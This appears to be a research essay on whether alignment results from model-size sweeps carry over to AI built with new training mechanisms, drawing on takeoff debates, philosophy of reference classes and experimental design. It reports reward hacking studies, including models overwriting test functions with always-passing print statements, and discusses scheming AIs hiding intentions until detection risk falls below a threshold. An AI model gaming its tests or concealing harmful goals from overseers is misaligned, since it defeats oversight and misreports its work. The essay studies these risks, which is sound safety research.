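Some measures make capability look continuous partly by definition. Davidson's takeoff model uses "effective compute", which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms, so a better algorithm counts as extra compute. Capability can then rise smoothly with effective compute even if a better algorithm arrives suddenly, because effective compute jumps too.

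### A switch with no jump in capability

Even if Alexander is right about capability, an alignment property can still jump. Suppose that the best systems using the old mechanism, m₀, score 100 points today and gain 6 points a year. Systems using a new mechanism, m₁, score 84 today and gain 14 a year. After t years, the scores are

capability under m₀ = 100 + 6t

capability under m₁ = 84 + 14t

Both reach 112 after two years. If developers switch then, the best system's capability starts growing by 14 points a year instead of 6, but it doesn't jump.

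Now suppose that the reward hacking rate is 1% under m₀ at every size, as in the invented laboratory's sweep, and 13% under m₁. The last system before the switch and the first one after it both score 112, but the reward hacking rate rises from 1% to 13%.

Capability is continuous here because developers timed the switch for when the two scores were equal. Nobody timed it to make the hacking rates equal. If the last m₀ model has size N₀ and the first m₁ model has size N₁, the hacking rate is continuous only if

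P(N₀, m₀) = P(N₁, m₁)

A sweep under m₀ estimates only the left side. The capability argument alone therefore doesn't save the sweep.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, released less than a month apart, come close to a real example. Thaman found that V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The match isn't exact, because R1-Zero's training also made it better at reasoning.

Developers might instead switch gradually by adding some reinforcement learning in each generation. If the hacking rate rose in proportion to the amount of reinforcement learning, it could go from 1% to 13% over six generations in steps of 2 points, and anyone who tested each generation would see the trend. But the rate may not rise in proportion. In the puzzle experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, some Qwen models hardly hacked at all until reinforcement learning began.

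Continuity gives researchers some time, because m₁ models are weaker than the best m₀ models for the first two years. With the numbers above, researchers who start testing a new mechanism once it comes within 10 points of the best systems would have 15 months before the switch. If m₁ gained 100 points a year instead, they would have less than six weeks, though capability would still rise without a jump.

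### Byrnes on the speed of a new paradigm

Byrnes expects the period of warning to be very short. He thinks most of the work on brain-like AGI will come before it seems relevant to AGI. Once it does, he guesses that developers will need between 0 and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models. He expects this last stage to take at most two calendar years, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could go all the way to superintelligence.

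His reason is that language models gain ability quickly by imitating human text, but this naturally limits them to roughly what humans already know. Brain-like AGI would have to work everything out from scratch. It would also attract little money or attention until it could do something that language models can't. Any obstacle to superintelligence would probably also stop it from using language and doing original intellectual work, so few obstacles would be left by the time people noticed it.

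Byrnes anticipates a reply in Christiano's style, that developers could make up for an AI's weaknesses early by running it faster, copying it or making it larger, which would spread progress out. He answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive work but still keeps it short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. Slow physical experiments might be such a bottleneck, though they would matter less in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

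He also expects the system to need very little compute, and guesses that one consumer gaming chip could train a human-level system from scratch. If so, developers wouldn't need to raise money by selling early versions, and the public might never use a weak version. On this view, researchers need alignment methods and test procedures before the new paradigm looks important.

Byrnes offers these numbers as rough guesses, and they depend on his belief that language models won't reach superintelligence first. But they show that the objection doesn't need a literal jump, because a fast enough kink would leave researchers almost no time to study m₁ before it became dangerous.

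### Whether alignment changes gradually

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has defended something close to continuity of alignment. His post *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* responds to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an AI called Sable develops its own goals during a training run. In the discussion below the post, Barak said he doesn't expect any alignment method to work one day and then fail completely because of a single 16-hour training run on 200,000 chips.

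He later explained that the run in the book was a small addition to a trained model, not a new and larger one. He agrees that behaviour can get worse with scale, but thinks researchers could see this happening. He expects tendencies such as acting covertly to change gradually, if at all, from one generation to the next, and he expects failures to get larger long before any could kill everyone.

Barak says researchers can learn useful lessons if dangerous systems turn out to be scaled-up versions of current ones. If superintelligence requires completely different approaches, he thinks people should expect it later and worry less about current models. That may be a good reason to expect more time, but it isn't a reason to think that a sweep of current models would describe systems built with those approaches. A reply to his post adds that even if progress is continuous, people still need to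 generalize from failures they can survive to failures they can't.

Behaviour can also change abruptly when the mechanism stays the same. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that could hide from its operators 95% of what its actions mean might do nothing suspicious, to avoid getting caught, while an AI that could hide everything would act.

Suppose an AI with a harmful goal values success at 1 and getting caught at −19. If its chance of escaping detection is q, acting is worth q − 19(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above 95%. If q rose from 90% to 94% over several generations, tests would find no attempts. At 96%, the AI would act at the first opportunity, even though its goal had not changed and its ability had risen only slightly.

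Barak thinks such perfect restraint is unlikely, because an AI that still makes mistakes at other tasks would have to hide its intentions without a single mistake, generation after generation. In the example, an AI that overestimated q would act too early and get caught, which would warn researchers.

Another commenter described a harder case, in which AIs can reliably hide their intentions above some level of ability but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the less able AIs, which might differ in important ways from the ones that escape detection. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but he still thinks work on current and upcoming models will provide useful insights. The disagreement is largely about how soon AIs will become good at hiding their intentions compared with how soon they will become dangerous, and nobody has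 measured the latter.

### Gradual progress and danger

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff seems more likely overall to end well than a fast one, but isn't unambiguously safer. One reason is that powerful AI would already be causing huge economic and social changes before it became superhuman.

Someone who believes in gradual progress can still be very worried, as Christiano's recent statements show. In September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he had long believed in a relatively gradual takeoff but now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two months later, according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he began the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the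 next 3 years." By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them.

In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano also estimated roughly a 10% risk of takeover within a year, and about a one in three chance of superintelligence in that time if developers don't slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz (2026) gives further extracts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is increasingly automating AI research, which could speed up progress rapidly. He sees very little chance that the transition will happen "in a way that looks smooth."

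An acceleration of this kind could contradict his 2018 prediction even without a jump in capability. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled world output within the following year, there would have been no earlier four-year period in which output doubled, so the takeoff would have been fast by his definition.

Christiano's worry about alignment doesn't require a jump either. He told Patel that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

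## Which systems count as evidence about future ones?

Even if AI progress is gradual, forecasters who use today's systems to predict a later one have to decide which of them are similar enough to it to count as evidence. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one, and different sets can give very different estimates.

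### The problem in philosophy

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Suppose also that its records show that 55% of 50-year-old men reach 80, but only 35% of the smokers and 75% of the marathon runners do. The man belongs to all three groups, and the records include too few smokers who run marathons to give a reliable figure for them.

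Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, advised estimating the probability of a case from the narrowest class of similar cases that has reliable statistics. This is hard for an AI with a new mechanism, because there may be no earlier systems with that mechanism. A forecaster then has to use a wider class, and there are several ways to choose one.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that people who treat probability as a degree of belief face the problem as much as those who define it as frequency, because they still have to decide which facts should guide their beliefs. Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if we treat every probability as conditional. The man then has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs, but no single chance overall. Hájek concedes that this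 doesn't tell the insurer which of these chances to rely on.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem efficiently, though the tools can't solve it for one individual. An insurer with thousands of customers can check which groupings predict well, but the first AI with a new mechanism is an individual case.

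### Goodman on which patterns carry over

Nelson Goodman asked why some patterns support predictions and others don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives two of his examples. One piece of copper conducting electricity is evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room being a third son is no evidence that the other men are. The copper pattern also applies to hypothetical cases. If the object in your hand were copper, it would conduct, but walking into the room wouldn't make anyone a third son.

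The invented laboratory from earlier sections found a reward hacking rate of 1% at every model size under recipe A. That rate could be a stable fact about such models, as in the copper example, or a coincidence of the laboratory's choices, as in the room example. The researchers can treat it as stable only if they believe these models would still have hacked on 1% of tasks under recipe B.

In his best-known example, Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things that people examine before some future date and find green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two hypotheses make conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

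We can similarly call one of the laboratory's models "steady" if it hacks on 1% of tasks under recipe A or on 13% under any other recipe. All the models in the sweep are steady, so the sweep fits "all models are steady" as well as it fits "all models hack on 1% of tasks".

Few people take grue seriously, because they have no reason to think a stone's colour depends on when it is examined. But there is reason to think the training recipe affects reward hacking, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero exploited flaws far more often than V3, a model of the same size. So although "steady" is an artificial word, it might describe the world better than the simple generalization does.

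Goodman's own answer was that we should prefer "green" to "grue" because people have often used "green" in past predictions. He called such words entrenched. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, Howard Kahane argued that this does not solve the problem. Even if it does, it helps little here, because terms such as "evaluation awareness" and "large language model" are too new to have much of a record.

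### Four candidate classes

People who forecast the behaviour of future AI use at least four reference classes, from narrow to broad:

| Reference class | What it implies | Who reasons this way |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, larger model | A model-size sweep applies directly | Chaudhary and colleagues, when they forecast evaluation awareness |
| All large language models | Results carry over if the next system is still a language model | Most AI safety researchers, according to Byrnes |
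| All deep learning | Facts about how networks learn carry over, but particular behaviours may not | Some of Ruthenis's critics |
| Everything shaped by an optimizer, including brains | Human history is evidence about AI | Soares and Pope, with opposite conclusions |

Larger models built with the same recipe provide the most precise data, but this group doesn't include systems with new mechanisms.

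In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them agree, when asked directly, that the algorithms might change a lot on the way, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't. If he is right, these people are using all language models as their reference class without having chosen to.

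*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that much alignment work studies a model on its own, and that the results are unlikely to generalize to the same model working as an agent inside a scaffold. It concedes that the evidence is preliminary and the size of the difference is unclear. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly argues that showing that a text model can use deceptive strategies does not prove that an agent would use them over many steps in pursuit of a goal. It recommends treating present scores as baselines that show which properties most urgently need study, a more modest use than forecasting.

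One reader of *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* proposed a historical test of whether deep learning systems in general count as evidence about future ones. The reader argued that someone sent back to 2010 to learn about today's language models would do well to study the neural networks of the time, including those that recognized handwritten digits. Ruthenis agreed that this person would learn useful lessons about how such networks learn and how to study them, but not which particular algorithms a language model would learn. A reward hacking rate is closer to a fact about a model's particular algorithms than to a general lesson about neural networks.

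The broadest class includes brains. Pope writes in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that the formation of human values is not that complex and doesn't rely on principles very different from those behind deep learning, which supports studying people and neural networks together. Pope is fairly optimistic, while Soares, who draws on human evolution, is pessimistic. They differ about which feature of the human case will recur, so putting brains and AI in one class does not settle their disagreement.

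### Ruthenis's claim and the replies

Ruthenis uses humans as the reference class for a different reason. Ruthenis worries about AI that can model the world, make long plans and deceive people, and the only known systems that do this well are humans and some groups of humans. Ruthenis compares studying language models to learn about such an AI to studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a debate about moral philosophy.

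Many people treat the absence of hidden scheming in language models as evidence that AGI will be safe. In 2023, Ruthenis agreed that these models don't scheme but inferred that they are not on the way to AGI. In this view, the models are both safe and limited because of the abilities they lack, so developers could make them a thousand times larger without danger.

One commenter replied that humans are a poor guide unless we know which of their traits to project onto future systems. Humans can plot against each other, but they also tend to care about other people and not to destroy the world. Generalizing from the second set of traits would lead to a very different conclusion. The commenter argued that an analogy needs a shared causal mechanism behind the outcome. For example, an electronic circuit can simulate a spring because similar equations govern both.

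Another commenter questioned whether general ability requires hidden scheming. A language model might be able to do complicated planning only in written text, not within a forward pass, the single run of the network that produces each token. People could then read its plans, if it wrote them honestly. The commenter put the chance of such an AI automating research at about 15%, and Ruthenis considered the combination incoherent.

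A third reply imagined that people fear an alien invasion and scientists capture an animal as clever as a chimpanzee from the aliens' planet. The commenter thought that getting it to follow instructions, summarize novels and avoid harming anyone would solve a decent chunk of the problem. Ruthenis compared this reasoning to that of a tribe that adopts a friendly puppy from a nearby city and concludes that the city's rulers mean well.

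The commenter answered that language models are far more capable than puppies and still easy to steer. They estimated that such models provide 1.5:1 or 2:1 evidence that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-seeking, meaning that today's models are 1.5 to 2 times as likely to look as they do if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Evidence of that strength would raise a 50% credence to between 60% and 67%, and a 10% credence to between 14% and 18%. This change is modest, but larger than "nearly no data" suggests.

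Ruthenis also described a result that would count against the theory. While writing software, an AI would recognize that it had run into an unsolved mathematical problem, develop new theory to solve it and finish working software. AIs would have to do such things routinely and in most fields, while being relatively similar to the models of 2023 and safe in the way that Ruthenis thought those models were.

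OpenAI's October 2026 results partly meet this test, since they show that an AI can develop new mathematics with little human direction. But the test also covers other fields, and outsiders can't tell how similar the model is to those of 2023.

A defender of Ruthenis could say that reinforcement learning had already put these models in a different class from those of 2023. But if they are now closer to AGI, experiments on them are more relevant to it. If they are still in the same class, language models are more capable of original research than Ruthenis expected. Either way, the claim that current AIs provide nearly no data is harder to defend in 2026 than in 2023.

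### Alexander's family tree

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten arranges the main steps towards today's models as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of thought in 2024. Alexander suggests asking how recent a common ancestor AGI will share with current models, rather than making a yes-or-no decision about which systems count as evidence.

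Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and thinks it will probably use deep learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of language models, usually say the field went wrong with the Transformer. LeCun thinks AGI could still come from deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Even if they are right, AGI may build on most of the same research as today's models.

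To estimate how soon a new branch might appear, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. It follows from assuming that we are looking at a random moment in the paradigm's life. If a fraction f of that life has passed, the remaining wait is T(1 − f)/f. With every value of f equally likely, the chance that the wait is at most t years is

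t / (T + t)

Alexander gives the estimates for deep learning and the Transformer, rounding 5.3 years to 5. The other two rows follow from the same formula.

| Size of the next advance | Age in 2026 (years) | 25% chance within (years) | 50% chance within (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Training on human feedback | 4 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Long chains of thought | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

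Alexander's arithmetic is correct. For an advance as large as the Transformer, the chance is 3/(9 + 3) = 25% within three years and 9/(9 + 9) = 50% within nine. The same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years, so it doesn't justify confidence that a new paradigm is either close or far away.

Choosing a row raises the reference class problem again. If someone thinks a change the size of long reasoning would be enough to alter an alignment property, their median wait is two years, not nine. The formula also depends only on age. Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter because the number of researchers is growing and will eventually include AI researchers, although the easiest discoveries may already have been made.

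A tree also leaves out borrowing between branches. A reasoning model combines the Transformer with reinforcement learning, which has its own long history. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that the brain-like AGI he expects will have more in common, for safety purposes, with MuZero than with a language model. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, learned to play board games and video games by planning with its own model of the game. A researcher who looked only for the latest common ancestor might overlook MuZero, even though it is more recent than the Transformer.

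### Counting past changes with Laplace's rule

Researchers could also ask how often an alignment property has survived a change of mechanism. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating such chances from a few cases. If nothing is known in advance about the survival rate, and the property has survived s of n changes, the chance that it survives the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

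Suppose a property has survived all four changes so far. The chance that the next change breaks it is 1/6, or 17%.

Now suppose a researcher finds the same property in 40 models of different sizes and counts each model as a separate success. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/42 chance of a break, or 2.4%. That is a reasonable first estimate for another model from the same sweep, but not for a model with a new mechanism. All 40 models share a recipe, so they provide no evidence about what happens when the recipe changes. For this question n is 0, and the rule gives a 50% chance of a break, even if the sweep is extended to 400 models.

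The estimate of 17% is better, but it depends on how researchers count changes and on an arbitrary starting assumption. A researcher who counts two of the four changes as one gets 1/5, or 20%, and one who splits the four into ten gets 1/12, or 8%. The rule treats every survival rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Another standard assumption, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 10% for the same four cases.

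The rule also treats all changes as alike. Instruction tuning, human feedback, long reasoning and tool use all kept pre-training on human text. If the next mechanism drops that pre-training, the four successes may be weak evidence about how it will turn out, and n may again be 0 for changes that large.

Selection can also bias the estimate, because a researcher who notices that a property has always survived may have overlooked properties that didn't. If one of the four changes had broken the property, as reinforcement learning appears to have done to DeepSeek's low rate of reward hacking, the estimate would be 2/6, or 33%.

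Even if we accept a 17% risk of a break from one change, the risk is higher over several. After four successes, the chance of three more in a row is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 5/8, which leaves a 37.5% chance of at least one break.

Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise, then warned against relying on the count alone. Someone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the number of past sunrises justifies. Similarly, we can learn more from knowing what produces an alignment property than from counting the models that have it.

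### When a result should transfer

The most important thing to compare is where a system's motives come from. People usually trust a kind stranger, and they are usually right to, because most humans have social instincts that make them care about others. Byrnes thinks it was also reasonable to infer good motives from kind behavior in early chatbots, but that this inference would fail for brain-like AGI, which might be kind only while kindness was useful.

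A simple calculation shows how such a difference can arise while tests find nothing wrong. Suppose that after pre-training, 55% of a model's behaviour is good and stays good, 5% is good only until an opportunity for harm appears, and 40% is visibly bad. Training on human feedback removes the visibly bad part but can't distinguish between the other two, so they become 92% and 8% of the total, still in a ratio of 11 to 1. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to worsen this ratio, but he doesn't measure by how much. If he is right, evidence that a model's good behaviour is genuine should carry over to a larger model with the same mix of training, and less well to one with much more reinforcement learning.

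Shared training data is a weaker reason to expect transfer, because transfer also depends on how the new system uses the data. A language model and a brain-like AGI might learn from the same text, but on Byrnes's account only the language model would pick up people's habits from it. Results about a system's knowledge might therefore carry over from one to the other even when results about its goals don't.

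It also matters whether a good result depends on a limit that the new mechanism would remove. If a model never deceives its operators because it can't plan well enough, it may start to when it can plan better. The result is more likely to last if the model is already able to deceive them and doesn't. Researchers should also measure the property under the conditions in which people will use the system, because a model's answers to a questionnaire, for example, may poorly predict what it does with tools and several hours to work.

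Some findings have already carried over between very different systems. In the 2010s, researchers collected examples of programs that exploited badly written scoring rules, such as a Tetris program that paused the game. Byrnes says that worries about this behavior became unfashionable after ChatGPT appeared, and that some people treated them almost as a joke. Then developers started training language models by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the models began to exploit flaws in the tests.

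The Tetris program shared almost nothing with a language model except that it was built to earn a high score under an imperfect rule. That similarity was enough to predict the kind of failure, but not how common it would be. In Thaman's tests, models trained with reinforcement learning failed this way in anywhere from zero to more than one in ten runs.

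## How can an experiment vary the mechanism as well as the size?

Models trained with reinforcement learning differ widely in how often they hack their rewards, but they also differ in size, data and much else. To separate these effects, researchers can train models of several sizes under several training recipes and fit one formula to all the results.

### A formula with a term for the mechanism

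A simple version of the formula is

P = β0 + β1·log N + γm + δm·log N + error

P is still the alignment property and N is still the model's size, but m now labels the whole recipe, including its mechanism. β0 and β1 are the level and slope of the trend under a reference recipe. Recipe m shifts the level by γm and changes the slope by δm. Statisticians call this change in slope an interaction. The error covers everything else, such as chance differences between training runs.

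A sweep under one recipe produces one line, with one level and one slope. If every model uses recipe B, the level is β0 + γB and the slope is β1 + δB, and more data from recipe B cannot separate the terms in either sum.

Suppose the invented laboratory from earlier sections uses recipe A as its reference. Recipe B adds reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and recipe C adds reinforcement learning scored by another model. The laboratory finds these hacking rates, with log N as the base-10 logarithm of the size in billions of parameters:

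| Recipe | 1B | 10B | 100B | Shift γ (points) | Change of slope δ (points per tenfold increase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12 | 0 |
| C | 3% | 7% | 11% | 2 | 4 |

C looks safer than B at every size tested, but if the trends continue, C's rate at 1,000B will be 15% and B's will still be 13%. In that case, a laboratory that compared the recipes only at 1B would get their order at 1,000B wrong.

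Whether the slopes differ can also depend on the units. Suppose a tenfold increase in size raises the hacking rate from 1% to 2% under one recipe and from 10% to 18% under another. The slopes differ by 7 percentage points, but the odds roughly double under both recipes, so there is almost no interaction in terms of odds. Researchers should therefore choose the units before they see the data.

### A design with 45 training runs

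The laboratory could estimate all these terms by training models of three sizes under three recipes. It would run each combination five times with different random seeds, the numbers that set chance details such as the order of the training examples. That makes 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 training runs, and testing each model at two reasoning budgets gives 90 results.

These 90 results come from only 45 independent runs, however many tasks each model attempts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of misalignment that follows from reward hacking, warns that error bars based on test samples can understate the variation between training runs. With four or five runs per condition, the smallest p-value its test could give was 0.008. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of those splits completely separate the higher scores from the lower ones, so the smallest p-value is 2/252.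 With three runs per recipe, the smallest is 2/20, or 0.1.

If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, 15 runs under each recipe would estimate the average gap between two recipes with a standard error of about 0.7 points. The difference between their slopes would have a standard error of about 0.9 points per tenfold increase in size. At 1,000B, one step beyond the largest model, the standard error of the gap would grow to about 1.9 points, provided the lines stay straight.

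The compute needed depends mainly on whether the recipes can share their pre-training. In *LinMix* (2026), a study of training data, pre-training a 1B model on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours, and a 4B model on 80 billion tokens took about 1,700. If compute grows by the same factor again, a 16B model would take about 12,400. Fifteen separate runs at each of the three sizes would then take about 215,000 GPU-hours, and the models would still be trained on very little text. Google trained its 1B Gemma 3 model on about 60 times as many tokens as the 1B *LinMix* model.

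Most researchers cannot run this design at larger sizes. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of a 32B reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. Training fifteen such models one after another would occupy the cluster for more than two years. The developers later continued their best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or a twelfth of the cluster's GPU-hours over the original 56 days.

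The laboratory can therefore save a lot of compute by pre-training one model of each size and varying only the later training, but the five seeds would then not capture the variation that comes from pre-training. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured this variation with 45 new pre-training runs, the same number as in the design above. All 45 used one recipe, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and the sizes went up to only 410 million parameters to limit compute. Results were mostly stable, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers.

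Because a full factorial design, which tests every combination, costs so much, researchers also use cheaper designs:

| Design | What researchers do | What they can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | Train every size under every recipe | The shift and change of slope for each recipe tested | Very expensive at large sizes |
| Sibling comparison | Compare models that share a base and differ in later training | The shift at the sizes where siblings exist | Siblings rarely exist at more than two sizes |
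| Pooling public models | Fit trends to many released models | Associations over a wide range of sizes and developers | Recipes differ in many ways at once |
| Held-out prediction | Fit on some recipes and predict others | How well a forecast carries over to the held-out recipes | The held-out recipes may closely resemble the others |

### Experiments that cross size with training method

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, came fairly close to a factorial design. They trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text, to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. Another also looked for keywords from a reference answer. A larger model then judged which responses were reward hacking:

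| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

The better reward reduced hacking at every size, but the reduction shrank from 17 points at 2B to 6 points at 32B. Straight lines through the two rows fall by about 10 points per tenfold increase in size for the better reward and about 20 for the other, so δ for the better reward is about +10. The interaction is much weaker in relative terms, because the better reward cut hacking by 40% at 2B and by 35% at 32B.

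Yao and colleagues also compared three reinforcement learning algorithms at 2B, 4B and 8B, using an extreme reward given only for one exact refusal phrase. DAPO produced hacking in 67.2% of responses at 2B and 45.5% at 8B, while GRPO's rate stayed between 48% and 53%. Testing only at 2B would have made DAPO look much worse than GRPO, but at 8B it was no worse.

Interactions don't always appear. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B as they trained against a weak grader. The undeserved share of newly awarded credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes.

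Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared eight post-training methods on Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B, using about 240 runs and only 235 GPU-hours. On school mathematics, SimPO, a preference-training method, scored lowest of the methods without reinforcement learning up to 3B, and highest at 7B. But the results for the reinforcement learning methods stop at 1.5B, so the study can't show how their effect changes above that size, where data would be most useful for testing the objection. Answer format also explains some of the pattern, since the untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under lenient marking.

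Li also found that a software bug had made supervised runs with different seeds identical, which hid the variation between seeds. After Li fixed the bug, the standard deviation between runs reached about 2 points.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, had a similar gap at the largest size. They took models they had deliberately trained to misbehave and trained them to give consistent answers across different samples or wordings of a question. Between 7B and 20B, where they ran five seeds, this training usually reduced reward hacking. At 70B, they could run only one seed, and reward hacking increased. They couldn't tell whether size or chance caused the reversal, and they call the result exploratory.

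Varying pre-training is harder still. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) considered pre-training one model on different texts to trace the source of cognitive biases, but judged this "costly and unrealistic". Instead, they fine-tuned two existing models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. Across 32 biases, such as choosing differently when a question mentions deaths instead of survivors, models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. For properties like these, an experiment that changed only the later training would miss the more important cause.

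*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids the cost of such experiments by using synthetic reasoning problems, which let the researchers control pre-training, reinforcement learning and an intermediate stage separately. It measures reasoning ability, not alignment, but alignment researchers could copy the approach.

### Siblings and contamination by earlier training

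Sibling comparisons take little extra compute because developers have already trained the models. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero gives an estimate of γ for reward hacking, but not of δ, because the pair comes in only one size.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared 12 saved models from different stages of post-training in three model families. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Before collecting data, Naboulsi had predicted an interaction between training and type of question, with the rise concentrated on the questions where fabrication was most tempting. The prediction failed, but the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect if it existed. The prediction failed again after three more models raised that chance to 83%. So a study that clearly shows a large shift can still miss an interaction.

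The three original base models, which had received no post-training, fabricated less when the prompt asked for citations, but a 72B base model that Naboulsi added later fabricated more.

Pairs of models trained differently from the same base are rare at two sizes, and a shared base doesn't guarantee a clean comparison. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the Olmo 3 developers made an assistant version and a reasoning version at both 7B and 32B. Two sizes are enough to fit a line for each version, but not to check whether the trend is linear. Both versions received fine-tuning on reasoning examples and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of adding either.

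A similar problem affects experiments that start from a released model, because the model may already have had the training that the experiment is supposed to add. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the hacking rate from 1% to 13% in total, but the released model has already had some of that training and starts at 7%. The researchers would measure an increase of 6 points instead of 12.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, chose two models from late 2024, Phi-4-mini (4B) and Llama-3.2-3B, which they describe as the last generation of instruction-tuned models before RLVR became a standard part of post-training. They argue that in newer models, earlier reinforcement learning could interact with the hacking they wanted to study, or hide it.

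Both models trained on programming problems and could overwrite the function that tested their code. They first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, because the new tests contained checks that their own code couldn't pass. They went back to solving the problems honestly, but succeeded too rarely to earn much reward. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. Both models followed this pattern with all five seeds.

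Wu and Tang later repeated part of the experiment on Qwen3, a model family already trained with reinforcement learning. Without any countermeasure, the final hacking rates were 79.0% at 4B and 75.2% at 8B, compared with 99.9% for Phi-4-mini and 78.9% for Llama. Earlier reinforcement learning didn't prevent hacking, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it changed the rate, because the models also differ in data and architecture.

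Contamination can also come from fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues could trace the hacking in their puzzle experiments to a few cheating examples only because they controlled the fine-tuning data. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't check its fine-tuning data for such examples.

### Pooling public models

Researchers can look for trends in results from many released models instead of training their own. This covers more sizes and developers than any single laboratory could afford, but nobody chose the models to separate one cause from another. Developers usually give larger models more data, for example, so size and data rise together. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026), which fits scaling laws to public models, notes that the exponents for size and data therefore trade off against each other. It also says that its coefficients for how types of data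 combine show associations, not causes.

Model families can also have different slopes. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how well probes could detect properties such as false statements from the activations of 20 base models in five families. A trend fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the probe's error on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. But for false statements, each doubling of size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. A tenfold increase in size would therefore cut the error by about 60% in Qwen3.5 and 21% in Ministral-3, so a single pooled slope would not fit either family well.

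*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) pooled public benchmark scores for 63 base models from 16 families to study a question closer to alignment, whether truthfulness improves along with reasoning. It compared each model with the next larger one in its family on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. In many families, truthfulness fell as reasoning improved among the small models, then rose with it among the larger ones.

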